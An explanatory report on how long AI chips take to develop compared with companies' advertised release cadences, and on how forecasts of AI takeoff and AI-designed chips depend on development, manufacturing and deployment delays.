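The 18-month figure is a poor guide to how long Nvidia takes to develop a chip today. Its first successful graphics chip, the RIVA 128 of 1997, had about 3.5 million transistors, while Blackwell has 208 billion. A graphics card also went into a standard PC, whereas Rubin needed new processors, switches and network chips to be ready at the same time.

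## What do claims of new chips every six or nine months mean?

Tesla, AMD and Meta have all announced plans to produce AI chips at intervals of a year or less. These claims are best read as describing release cadence. Where the public record allows an estimate, each chip takes much longer to develop than the advertised interval.

### Tesla's nine-month design cycle

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that the design of AI5, Tesla's next in-house AI processor, was "almost done" and that AI6 was in its early stages. He listed three more chips to follow and said Tesla was "aiming for a 9 month design cycle". insider.gr's *Tesla* (2026) reproduces the post.

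A "design cycle" could be the time Tesla spends designing one chip or the interval between one finished design and the next. Two months earlier, Musk had more clearly said that he wanted to bring a new chip design into volume production every 12 months, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Confirms AI5 Chip Design Nears Completion*. That target is a cadence, and the nine-month figure is probably a more ambitious version of it. DonanımHaber's *Tesla’nın yapay zeka çipleri için radikal yol haritası* also interprets the figure as a new chip every nine months.

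The dates of the two chips support this reading:

| Date | AI5 | AI6 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Musk calls the design finished | Samsung wins the contract to make it |
| November 2025 | Close to tape-out | Work has begun |
| January 2026 | Design "almost done" | "Early stages" |
| April 2026 | Tape-out | In development |
| December 2026 | | Target for tape-out |
| Mid-2027 | Volume production expected | |

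Invezz's *Musk says Tesla nearing AI5 chip completion, begins work on AI6* (2025) describes the Samsung contract, and International Business Times' *Elon Musk Hails Tesla AI5 Chip Tape-Out Success* covers the AI5 tape-out. The AI6 target comes from Musk's remark in March that Tesla might be able to tape out the chip in December (Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s AI Hardware Push* (2026)).

If Tesla meets that target, the two tape-outs will be eight months apart, slightly less than Musk's nine. But its engineers will have spent at least 13 months designing AI6, because they had already started by November 2025. The time between tape-outs can be shorter than the design time only because the engineers began AI6 at least five months before AI5 taped out.

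Tape-out also comes well before volume production. According to DonanımHaber, Musk confirmed that samples of AI5 might arrive earlier but that Tesla would not have the hundreds of thousands it needs for cars until mid-2027. That is about 14 months after tape-out. If AI6 takes as long to go from tape-out to volume production, it will reach volume in early 2028, at least 27 months after work on it began. If each chip takes 27 months, Tesla would need three in development at once to ship one every nine months.

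Musk's statements that a design is finished are a poor guide to these dates. In January, Electrek noted that he had called AI5 "finished" six months earlier. Tesla taped out the chip nine months after that first claim, a gap as long as the entire proposed nine-month cycle.

Tesla's past releases have been much further apart. Its first in-house chip reached cars in 2019, and AI4 followed in 2023. In October, *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) still put AI5 production in 2027, which would make both intervals about four years. Car buyers may wait longer. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Musk's November statement that "Cars will remain at AI4". Tesla now plans to use AI5 first in its Optimus robots and AI training computers, according to *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw Computing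 Power* (EconoTimes, 2026).

DonanımHaber cites experts who think a nine-month cycle is possible only if Tesla keeps the same core architecture, software model and memory system, and makes limited changes such as adding computing units or moving to a new process. Musk has suggested a larger improvement for AI6, saying one chip could match two AI5 chips while using the same area and manufacturing process. Tesla would have to get most of that gain from a better design or faster memory, and such a gain is more plausible for a chip that has been in design for more than a year.

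### AMD's yearly accelerators

AMD uses the word "cadence" itself. In June 2024, AMD (2024) promised yearly releases of its Instinct accelerators, which compete with Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It planned three:

| Planned date | Accelerator | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | MI325X | Up to 288 GB of newer memory |
| 2025 | MI350 series | New architecture, CDNA 4 |
| 2026 | MI400 series | New architecture, then called CDNA "Next" |

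AMD's MI325X is a memory refresh of the MI300 series. AMD planned to follow it with new architectures in two consecutive years, whereas Nvidia releases an Ultra refresh between new architectures. This makes AMD's plan look faster, although a new architecture name does not show how much of the design has changed.

In AnandTech's *An Interview with AMD’s CTO Mark Papermaster*, Papermaster said AMD overlapped its designs by using "a constantly leapfrogging set of design teams", which let it work to a cycle of 12 to 18 months. If an idea misses the deadline for one chip, the team on the next generation picks it up.

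Papermaster also said that AMD's public roadmap covered the current generation and the next two, and that AMD had teams looking further ahead. At 12 to 18 months per generation, the first chip beyond the roadmap would arrive three to four and a half years after the current one, so some of AMD's engineers were already thinking about products that far away.

Work on a processor core can begin years before its release. In a 2018 video for the first anniversary of AMD's Ryzen processors, Mike Clark, the chief architect of their Zen cores, said that Zen 5 was already under way. TechRadar's *AMD is already working on advanced Zen 5 processors* noted that the Ryzen chips on sale still used the first Zen design. AMD unveiled Zen 5 in mid-2024, more than six years after Clark's statement.

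Tom's Hardware's *An interview with AMD's Mike Clark, the Father of Zen* counts five generations of Zen in seven years, or one about every 21 months. At that rate, a six-year development time means three or four core designs are in progress at once. Fewer than that probably had full teams, since a design "under way" in 2018 could have been a few architects with a list of ideas.

Less evidence is available for the accelerators. AMD had named the MI400 series by June 2024, 19 to 30 months before its planned release. But a company can name a chip on a roadmap before it starts work on the chip, as Nvidia may have done with Volta.

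### Four questions for reading a roadmap

Four questions help to separate cadence from development time:

- Which two events does the company measure between?
- How much of each chip is new?
- How many chips do its teams have in development at once?
- Are the dates for an announcement, for samples or for volume?

Meta has published enough about its plans to answer most of these questions. It designs a family of accelerators called MTIA with help from Broadcom. Meta (2026) said in March that it could release a new accelerator "every six months or less", compared with one to two years for the rest of the industry. Yee Jiun Song, the vice president in charge of the program, told CNBC that this was "unusual for any silicon company or team", as Tech Brew (2026) reported.

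Meta is measuring the time from one release to the next. *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), a longer Meta post published at the same time, also gives a rough development time. According to the post, engineers design chips for the AI models they expect, but the hardware often reaches production two years later, when the models may have changed. If Meta's own chips take two years to develop and one ships every six months, Meta needs four in development at once.

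Meta hasn't published when it started work on the four chips in its plan. But its post of 11 March 2026 already described the layout and memory of the last one, MTIA 500, which Meta expects to install in data centres at the end of 2027. MTIA 500 will therefore take at least 21 months from the start of work to installation.

Meta builds each of the four chips from *chiplets*, separate pieces of silicon that work together in one package, and can replace one kind of chiplet while keeping the others. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that MTIA 300's computing chiplet uses a 3 nm process and its input-output chiplet a 5 nm one, so a new process for one need not affect the other. The last three chips also use the same chassis, racks and network, so Meta can install a new chip in an existing rack. All four run the same software, so Meta's programmers don't have to rewrite their AI models for a new chip.

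| Chip | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | In production by March 2026 | Meta's first with chiplets and high-bandwidth memory |
| MTIA 400 | Manufacturing probably from September 2026 | Two computing chiplets instead of one, 72 linked chips instead of 16 |
| MTIA 450 | Data centres in first half of 2027 | Twice the memory bandwidth, new circuits for running language models |
| MTIA 500 | Data centres at end of 2027 | Four smaller computing chiplets, 50% more memory bandwidth |

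These are larger changes than a memory refresh. Meta says MTIA 400 is 400% faster than MTIA 300 on eight-bit numbers, or five times as fast. MTIA 400 has twice as many computing chiplets, so each chiplet must also be about two and a half times as fast. But xpu.pub (2026) describes even MTIA 300's computing architecture as similar to that of earlier MTIA chips, and SemiAnalysis reports that Meta will keep its existing architecture through the later MTIA 600.

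In September 2026 Meta had at least three of these chips in progress. It planned to start manufacturing a chip code-named Iris that month after six weeks of testing, according to a memo seen by Reuters (The Standard's *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*). Iris is probably MTIA 400, since MTIA 300 was already in production and MTIA 450 and MTIA 500 have different code names. Twelve prototypes of MTIA 450 arrived from TSMC on 1 September, and their performance was within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations (Asianet Newsable's *Meta To Reportedly Launch New AI Chip In 2027*). Engineers expected to finish designing MTIA 500 about a month later.

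MTIA 500 would then need about 14 months to go from a finished design to the data centre, more than twice the interval between Meta's releases. Much of that time goes into making and testing the chip. MTIA 450's prototypes showed no design faults, but in September Meta still had several months of testing and adjustment ahead, according to Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”*.

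The dates in the table refer to production or use in data centres, so they are more informative than launch announcements, though they still mix different events. If Meta keeps to its plan, the three intervals between March 2026, when MTIA 300 was in production, and the end of 2027 will average about seven months, which is close to its claim. The date for MTIA 450 may already have moved a little. In March, Meta scheduled "mass deployment" for early 2027, but by September it planned only to start installing the chip in the first half of that year, according to Mint's *Bid to cut Nvidia dependence?*.

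Meta has had more trouble developing a new architecture. It cancelled Olympus, a chip for both training and running AI models that would have arrived in 2028 or 2029. Song told Bloomberg that Meta wanted to concentrate on running models, partly because a chip that did both could cost 30% more. SemiAnalysis attributes the cancellation to an overly ambitious design and software that was far from ready. The two accounts are compatible, since a difficult project is likely to be expensive too.

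Meta has since started another new design, Phoebe, which SemiAnalysis expects to tape out in 2028, although some people at Meta think the company may cancel it too. If Phoebe takes as long as MTIA 500 to get from tape-out to data centres, it will arrive in 2029 or early 2030. At one chip every six months, Meta would release at least two chips between MTIA 500 and Phoebe.

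## How do arguments about AI takeoff use chip timing?

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI capabilities rise rapidly because AI increasingly does the work of improving AI. That work includes designing the chips AI runs on, so a forecast of takeoff needs an estimate of how soon better chips can arrive. The earliest forecasts based this estimate on the rate at which computers were improving, which reflects the output of many overlapping development programs. More recent forecasts estimate how long an improved design takes to come into use once it is finished, but exclude the time spent designing it.

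### The speed explosion

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) describes a *speed explosion*, in which computers design faster computers. Suppose processing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems as capable as human engineers take over processor design. Faster processors make the AI designers faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, computer speed doubles two years after AI reaches human level, again one year later, and then at intervals that keep halving. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so in theory computers become infinitely fast four years after AI reaches human level.

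Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks the process could still make computers far faster than humans. He distinguishes this process from the *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design more intelligent machines, since either could happen without the other. He also notes that Yudkowsky had marked the 1996 essay obsolete and no longer endorsed its predicted date or the hardware-trend reasoning behind that date.

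That essay, which Papworth (2005) reposted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, opens with three versions of one sentence: computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every two subjective years of work. Subjective time is time as the researchers experience it, so a researcher running at double speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. Only the first version is an observation, since the other two add a theory of what causes the doubling.

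Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Computing speed has been doubling every two years.
2. Each doubling takes a fixed amount of researchers' time, however many calendar years that time covers.
3. AI researchers run on the newest chips and think faster in proportion.
4. Everything else that chip development needs speeds up in the same proportion.
5. The chips are still far from any physical limit.

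The two years in the first premise are the interval between results, not the time spent developing a particular chip. Under tick-tock, for example, Intel released a new microarchitecture every two years, but each took about five years to develop.

### Solomonoff's equations

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose version is slower and more detailed. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. He argued that it would halve every two years once there were as many AI computer scientists as human ones. The acceleration in his version comes from having more researchers, rather than faster ones as in Yudkowsky's.

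In Solomonoff's two equations, m is the size of the computer science community, counting both humans and AIs; x is the computing power a dollar buys; and R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. Both m and x start at 1.

dm/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A m

The first equation means that the community grows by however many artificial researchers the year's budget can buy. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Together the equations give:

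dm/dt = A(m² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, m reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive budget. This takes about 4.6 years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy a whole second community (R = 1), about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and about 21.5 years with a hundredth.

Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. He expected machines equal to ten thousand human researchers to cost $100 million by about 2025, and assumed spending of $10 million a year from then on. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

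In these equations, a larger community makes computing cheaper immediately. If chips take L years to develop, today's prices should instead depend on the size of the community L years ago. This lag makes a large difference because the community in the equations is still less than four times its original size three years before the infinity point, so almost all of the growth happens within the time it takes to develop one leading-edge chip.

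### Which stages have to speed up

Yudkowsky (2008) later openly stated the premise about everything else speeding up, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He first asked whether chip development already sped itself up, since Intel's engineers used computers. He imagined restricting them to computers from 1998, or giving them sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that either change would move the doubling time for chips from 18 months to something like 17 or 19, because computing power was not what held the engineers back.

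A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern processor on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together and that the extra cost would be small. He had never worked at Intel and admitted that he was guessing.

He then imagined engineers who are themselves software, running on the chips their factories produce. If y is the subjective time they have experienced and t is calendar time, their speed is dy/dt. If chip speed grows exponentially with subjective time, then dy/dt = e^y in suitable units, and y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity at time C. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months and the next takes nine. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would make growth 64 times as fast, but giving them to Intel's human engineers would change little.

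To get this result, Yudkowsky assumed that the whole economy ran on the chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for factories. He also assumed that robotics would provide "fast manipulators and fast sensors". Otherwise, he wrote, progress in sensors and manipulators would set the pace and would have to replace chip speed in the equation. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it only to illustrate strong feedback. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which announced a longer paper on the subject, he listed the question of how far sensing and manipulating technologies would hold back faster thinkers.

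A simple example shows how much manufacturing time matters. Suppose a company's chips double in speed every 24 months. Each doubling takes 24 months of design work, followed by 12 months of manufacturing and testing. Development time is therefore 36 months, and the company has an average of 1.5 programs in development at once. On the day one of its chips ships, AI designers running on that chip at human speed take over the design work. They move to each new chip on the day it ships.

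| Doubling | Ships if every stage speeds up | Ships if only design speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| 2 | Month 36 | Month 42 |
| 3 | Month 42 | Month 54 |
| 4 | Month 45 | Month 60 |
| 5 | Month 46.5 | Month 66 |

If every stage speeds up, the dates match Yudkowsky's 1996 sequence exactly. When the designers double their speed in month 24, development time falls from 36 months to 18, and the interval between doublings falls from 24 months to 12. The company still has an average of 1.5 programs in development at once. In this case, starting from the interval between results causes no error, because the interval and the development time shrink together.

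If manufacturing and testing still take 12 months, the sequence fails at the second doubling. Every chip that ships before month 36 is fully designed by month 24, so the designers' new speed can't affect it. In month 48, when chip speed becomes infinite in the original argument, this company's chips are only four times as fast as at the start.

The doublings still speed up in this case because the factory can work on several designs at once. From month 54, the designers finish a new design every three months or less. But if the factory can introduce a new chip only every six months, doublings can't arrive more often than that.

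In both cases the company would have reached the first doubling without AI. Human engineers had already finished half the design when the AI designers took over, and the AI designers began at human speed.

### Three loops with different delays

Recent work on takeoff treats chips separately from software, which can improve much faster. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops. In each, AI improves something that leads to more capable AI, which can then improve it further.

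| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone could keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and ways of using a trained model | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

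The percentages are the authors' estimates, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because the next doubling then takes less time. Davidson and colleagues say that each doubling of the total resources spent on hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect fewer doublings from design and research work alone, and fewer still as chips approach physical limits, but probably more than one.

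On these estimates, chip technology is more likely than software to keep accelerating, but each cycle takes longer. The authors therefore expect software to drive most of the early progress even if AI automates both kinds of research on the same day. They also think chip research will be harder to automate, because its specialists do not work at AI companies and often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, and because its experiments need physical equipment.

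The chip technology loop includes work as different as chip design at companies such as Nvidia, process research at TSMC, and the development of manufacturing machines at ASML, the Dutch supplier of lithography equipment. In an appendix, the authors write that factories can often start printing a new chip design "without delay". An improvement to one of ASML's machines takes much longer, because ASML has to build the machine and a chipmaker has to install it before printing begins.

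Davidson and colleagues expect these delays to shrink. The parts of AI research with the shortest delays would produce progress first, and more capable AI could then find ways to shorten the others. In their fastest scenario, AI software improves at least a millionfold within months, which advances technology so much that the chip loops are fast from the start. They think computing power, counting software improvements, might eventually double in about a day, but they are unsure whether chip technology could keep up, because printing chips takes time.

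The best reply to the example with a fixed 12 months is that AI might shorten factory work. But very capable AI has to exist before anyone can use it to redesign the factories, so the chips available until then are those that today's factories can make.

### From a finished design to a useful number of chips

The authors give their figures for the chip technology loop in footnote 9. They write that new designs can begin printing "within weeks", but that printing as many chips as already exist would take longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. If the number of chips grows at the same rate, matching the existing stock takes about 12 months.

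The second step follows from the arithmetic of doubling. A company that makes one million chips in its first year, two million in its second and four million in its third has made seven million in total. In its fourth year it makes eight million, slightly more than in the previous three years combined.

Both figures start from a finished design, so neither includes definition, microarchitecture, logic design, verification or layout. That is sensible if AI can do all of that work in days, but it understates how long a new idea takes today. The table adds the missing stages, using the industry estimates and Nvidia's dates for Rubin given earlier.

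| Stage | Months | In the footnote? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to tape-out | 18–36 | No |
| Tape-out to first shipments | About 12 | Only the start of printing |
| First shipments to matching the existing stock | About 12 | Yes |
| Total | 42–60 | |

Manufacturing can start "within weeks", but the first shipments would take longer. Even if design were instant, a chip like Rubin would take about two years from tape-out to match the existing stock, unless AI also shortened manufacturing and testing.

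Matching the existing stock of chips could take more than 12 months, because rising prices make Nvidia's revenue grow faster than its output. But if the new chip is twice as fast as those in the stock, half as many provide the same computing power. Making that many takes about seven months at the same rate of growth, provided the factories switch entirely to the new chip on the first day.

An AI developer can benefit without matching the world's stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues note that a company could get enough chips for its largest training runs in less than 12 months by devoting a larger share of them to those runs, but it can do this only once because the share can't exceed 100%.

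The assumption that output keeps doubling every year is also open to doubt. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by someone who has deployed AI in chip factories for more than three years, estimates that output of the most advanced chips (below 7 nm) grows by 14% a year. It estimates that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a human professional, would raise this only to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years. Output would then double in just over four years, instead of a little over five.

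These figures are compatible with Nvidia's yearly doubling, because AI chips can take factory capacity from phones and PCs, and Nvidia can charge more for each chip. But AI chips would eventually use most of the advanced capacity, and their number could then grow only as fast as that capacity. The essay describes the obstacles in manufacturing with fair confidence but calls the growth estimate ultimately a guess.

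### The one-year delay in Davidson's model

Davidson had earlier built a quantitative model of takeoff for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which he describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The model's central quantity is the computing power available to train AI, adjusted for better software. Open Philanthropy says the model simulates software research, hardware research and increasing spending on training.

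Davidson measures takeoff from the moment AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to the moment it could do all of them. If AGI arrives by 2100, he puts the chance that takeoff takes less than three years at about 50%, less than one year at about 25%, and less than three months at about 10%. He says these probabilities are not robust.

The model includes a *hardware adoption delay*, defined as the years between a chip design and its commercial release. Users of the online version can change it:

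| Setting | Delay | Kind of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | None | A better design that existing production lines can print |
| Best guess | 1 year | An average over improvements that need a new factory and those that don't |
| Conservative | 2.5 years | An improvement that needs a new factory |

The best guess is an average, so it may not be right for either kind of improvement. If better designs arrived with no delay and improvements that needed a new factory took 2.5 years, an average of one year would mean that 40% of improvements were of the second kind.

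A delay of zero is too low for a leading-edge chip today, even on an existing production line. If every improvement that can use existing factories takes one year, as Rubin did after tape-out, and the other 40% need 2.5 years for a new factory, the average rises to 1.6 years. New factories may take longer during a takeoff, because the companies that make their equipment might have to expand first.

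The model's delay ends at commercial release, and the model has no separate setting for the time needed to make hundreds of thousands of chips and build a supercomputer from them. After release, a new chip still takes months or years to provide a significant share of the world's computing power. A longer delay would make software more important than hardware in the model's results.

Suppose takeoff lasts three years, close to Davidson's median. If a finished design takes one year to reach release and the new chips take another year to match the existing stock, only designs finished in the first year can have their full effect before takeoff ends. AI would be least capable in that first year, since Davidson defines takeoff as starting when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. If takeoff lasts less than a year, no chip designed during takeoff reaches the market before it ends.

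Davidson's account of very short takeoffs doesn't depend on such chips. In a takeoff of less than a year, he expects a rapid rise in spending on training to play a central role, achieved simply by using more of the world's existing chips. For longer takeoffs, he lists obstacles to faster hardware progress. New hardware researchers may need years to contribute at the cutting edge, and the supply chain for AI chips is so complex that companies will find it hard to expand production.

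### Four figures of about one year

Several unrelated quantities in chip development happen to be close to 12 months, which makes them easy to confuse:

| Figure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's release cadence | One product's release | The next product's release |
| Rubin's time after design | Tape-out | First shipments |
| Davidson's hardware delay | A chip design | Commercial release |
| Forethought's stock estimate | The current number of AI chips | Twice that number |

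The delay in Davidson's model comes from averaging over kinds of improvement, and the Forethought paper's estimate comes from the growth of Nvidia's revenue. Neither figure comes from a release schedule, so neither would have to change if Nvidia began releasing chips every six months by adding design teams. Nvidia would still need about a year to turn a finished design into a product, and doubling the stock of chips would still depend on how many the factories could make.

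Davidson's delay can be added to the stock estimate, because the count of new chips starts roughly when the product is released. The total is about two years from a finished design to a stock of new chips as large as the old one. Nvidia's yearly release cadence doesn't belong in this total.

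## Which interval limits a loop in which AI designs its own chips?

Development time limits the loop more than release cadence does. If AI systems design better chips and then run on them, they can't use a new chip to design its successor until that chip has been designed, manufactured and installed. Releasing chips more often only shortens the wait before work on the next design begins.

### Adding up the feedback delay

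The *feedback delay* is the time from an AI system improving a chip design to AI systems running on enough of the improved chips to matter. On average it is:

feedback delay = c/2 + L + D

The first two parts, the average wait for the next program to start and the development time, add up to the 42-month wait at the invented company. D, the *deployment time*, runs from the first volume shipment until enough of the new chips are in use. The table assumes that D is one year.

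| A new program starts | Feedback delay if L is 3 years | Feedback delay if L is 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Every year | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Every 6 months | 4.25 years | 3.25 years |
| Continuously | 4 years | 3 years |

If a company's chip programs take three years, releasing a chip every year instead of every two years cuts the delay from 5 years to 4.5. Keeping the two-year cadence but shortening each program by a year cuts the delay to 4 years. To reach 4 years by changing only the cadence, the company would have to start new programs continuously.

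The delay for a single idea depends on how long it waits for the next program to start. With a two-year cadence the total delay is 4 to 6 years, and with a yearly cadence it is 4 to 5. If the idea arrives on the day a program starts, the delay is 4 years with either cadence.

In this formula, c has to be the interval between programs that can use the idea. For an idea that needs a new Nvidia architecture, c is about two years, not one. Some ideas can skip part of the delay. For example, a program that has already reached physical design can still adopt a better way to place and wire circuits.

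### Separate lines of descent

Suppose AI designers can use each chip on the day it ships, and each pass through the loop takes L years and multiplies their design ability by g. Their ability then grows by a factor of g^(1/L) a year, a formula that does not include the release cadence. If g is 2 and L is 3, the factor is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.

The next table compares the design ability that each new chip supports at two companies with these values of g and L. Human engineers designed the chips that ship before year 3, and those chips are all equally good.

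| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip every 3 years | 1 | | | 2 | | | 4 |
| One chip every year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The second company releases three times as many chips, but its best chip is never better than the first company's. The chip it ships in year 4 comes from a program that began in year 1, when its AI designers were still running on a chip that humans had designed. Its chips form three interleaved lines of descent: years 0, 3 and 6; years 1, 4 and 7; and years 2, 5 and 8. Each line doubles every three years, just as the lessons from customers' experience reach every third chip.

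Cadence can still matter if a new chip ships between program starts. A company with three-year programs and a two-year cadence ships a chip in year 0, starts its next program in year 1 and ships the result in year 4. Its loop takes four years, so its design ability grows by 19% a year. Changing to a yearly cadence removes the one-year gap before the next program and raises growth to 26%, but shipping a chip every six months doesn't raise it further. If the company also needs a year to deploy each chip, the loop takes four years at all three cadences.

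Shorter programs have a much larger effect. Halving the program length, L, to 18 months raises growth to 59% a year. Three-year programs would match that rate only if each new chip made the AI designers four times as able, rather than twice as able.

### A model with continuous releases

The loop can also be written as an equation in which better chips arrive in a continuous stream:

x′(t) = a x(t − τ)

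Here x(t) is design ability at time t, x′(t) is how fast it is rising, a measures how productive the designers are, and τ (tau) is the delay in years. Today's rate of improvement depends on design ability τ years ago, because that is when AI systems began designing the chips arriving now.

To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that ability grows exponentially, so that x(t) = e^(rt). Putting this into the equation gives r e^(rt) = a e^(r(t − τ)), and dividing both sides by e^(rt) leaves:

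r = a e^(−rτ)

The growth rate r appears on both sides of the equation. When ability grows faster, the AI systems of τ years ago are weaker compared with today's, so their work adds proportionally less. With a delay of three years, raising a from 1 to 10 per year raises r only from about 0.35 to 0.83 per year, which cuts the doubling time of ability from about two years to ten months. Without a delay, r would equal a, and the same change would cut the doubling time from about eight months to 25 days.

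*On the Lambert W Function* (Corless, Gonnet and colleagues, 1996) solves this equation for a delay of one unit of time, using the Lambert W function, the inverse of we^w. For other delays, the solution is r = W(aτ)/τ. *Analytical solution of the Sommerfeld-Page equation* (2023) derives the same condition for a general delay. The equation also has infinitely many other solutions that oscillate, but the one from the main branch of W dominates in the long run (*Some Special Cases in the Stability Analysis of Multi-Dimensional Time-Delay Systems*, 2014).

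Ability can grow faster at first than it does in the long run. Suppose that ability has been constant at 1 for the past three years, a is 10 and the delay is three years. For the next three years, all the arriving chips come from designers with an ability of 1, so ability rises by 10 a year and reaches 31. The designs begun during those years then start to arrive, and ability reaches 511 in year 6 and 6,391 in year 9. Growth over each three-year period falls from 31-fold to about 16-fold and then about 12.5-fold, approaching the long-run rate of 12-fold. Without the delay, ability would have grown about ten-trillion-fold in the first three years.

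The next table gives the long-run growth rate r for the feedback delays calculated earlier, treating each average delay as fixed.

| Delay | How it arises | r if a = 1 | r if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | c = 2, L = 3, D = 1 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 4.5 years | Yearly cadence instead | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 4 years | Two-year cadence, L = 2 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 3 years | L = 3, with no wait or deployment time | 0.35 | 0.83 |

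The model is only an illustration. It relies on several assumptions:

- Every improvement takes the same time to come into use, and that time never changes.
- Designers with twice the ability add twice as much ability each year, however good the chips already are.
- Design ability rises only through better chips, with no contribution from software or human engineers.
- The company and its factories can always make and install enough of the new chips.

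Some of these assumptions make the modeled growth too fast and others make it too slow. Chips would eventually approach physical limits, which would lower a. But AI designers could improve a lot between chips through better software, since Davidson and colleagues put the main delay in the software loop at about three months. AI could also shorten the chip delay itself, which would make growth speed up over time. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, and the model is more useful for showing that, with a fixed delay of several years, even a tenfold increase in the designers' productivity has a modest effect on growth.

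Economists use similar equations for factories and machines that take time to build. In *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, Bambi (2008) adds this delay to a simple growth model and proves that the economy still settles on a single steady growth path, but oscillates on the way there. A chip company could see similar oscillations, because an unusually good or bad year for design affects its products several years later.

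### How long a new chip takes to spread

The examples so far assumed a deployment time of one year. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated each generation's share of the computing power of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips. Times in the table start from the quarter in which each generation first shipped, which was the second quarter of 2020 for Ampere and the fourth quarter of 2022 for Hopper.

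| Months since the quarter of first shipment | Ampere's share | Hopper's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 6 | 24% | 9% |
| 9 | 36% | 17% |
| 12 | 49% | 33% |
| 15 | 59% | 49% |
| 18 | 66% | 59% |
| 24 | 79% | 77% |

Ampere passed half of the total after 12 to 15 months and Hopper after 15 to 18. These figures could be wrong by a few months. Epoch assumed that customers start using a chip three months after buying it, which it described as a loose estimate. It also estimated the mix of generations from known computing clusters, which account for only about 20% of Nvidia's sales.

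Blackwell spread faster. The think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Blackwell would supply about 65% of the combined computing power of Hopper and Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, roughly a year after its first shipments. Including Epoch AI's figures for older chips lowers that to about 60%. The number of Blackwell chips is uncertain. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 3 million by October 2025, while the model in Epoch's documentation gives 2.54 million. Combined with IFP's performance figures and each source's count of Hopper chips, these totals give Blackwell between 57% and 63% of the two generations' computing power in October. These shares are based on chips shipped, some of which were probably not yet running.

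Blackwell could spread so fast because the world's stock of AI computing power was growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. If the stock triples in a year and every new chip belongs to the latest generation, that generation supplies two thirds of the total at the end of the year, compared with half if the stock only doubles. Deployment time therefore depends mainly on how much computing power factories can add relative to what customers already have.

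A faster cadence doesn't change that, and it can even prevent any one chip from becoming dominant. If the stock doubles every year and a company replaces each chip after six months, no chip ever supplies more than 29% of the total. An idea can still spread beyond that share if the next chip also uses it.

The number of chips an AI developer needs depends on what it wants to do. To offer a larger AI model to a very large number of users, it needs many of the new systems. By an informal estimate, cloud companies start renting out a new system 6 to 9 months after the first deliveries, and a developer needs another 12 to 18 months to get enough of them, for a total of 18 to 27 months.

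A team of AI chip designers might need far fewer chips. In the first quarter of 2023, one quarter after the H100 began shipping, Hopper made up only 3% of Nvidia's installed computing power, but that was equivalent to about 28,000 H100s. A company that gave its first chips to its own AI designers could therefore reduce D to a few months, though its customers would have to wait longer. This would help most if the designers' ability depended on how many copies were running or how fast they ran. If they first needed a more capable AI model, the developer would also have to train one on the new chips.

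These estimates give a rough feedback delay of 54 to 78 months, or four and a half to six and a half years, for a new Nvidia architecture. The wait for the next architecture program averages 12 months. Development is the longest part, at an estimated 30 to 48 months. The chip then takes another 12 to 18 months to supply half of Nvidia's installed computing power. If three months of deployment were enough, the delay would still be about four to five years.

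### What a faster cadence gains

More frequent releases still help AI developers, partly by giving them newer hardware. If a company releases a chip every two years, its latest chip is on average a year old. With yearly releases, the average is six months. If chips double in speed every two years, that six-month difference makes the latest chip about 19% faster on average. Customers get this gain only once, and chips then improve at the same rate as before.

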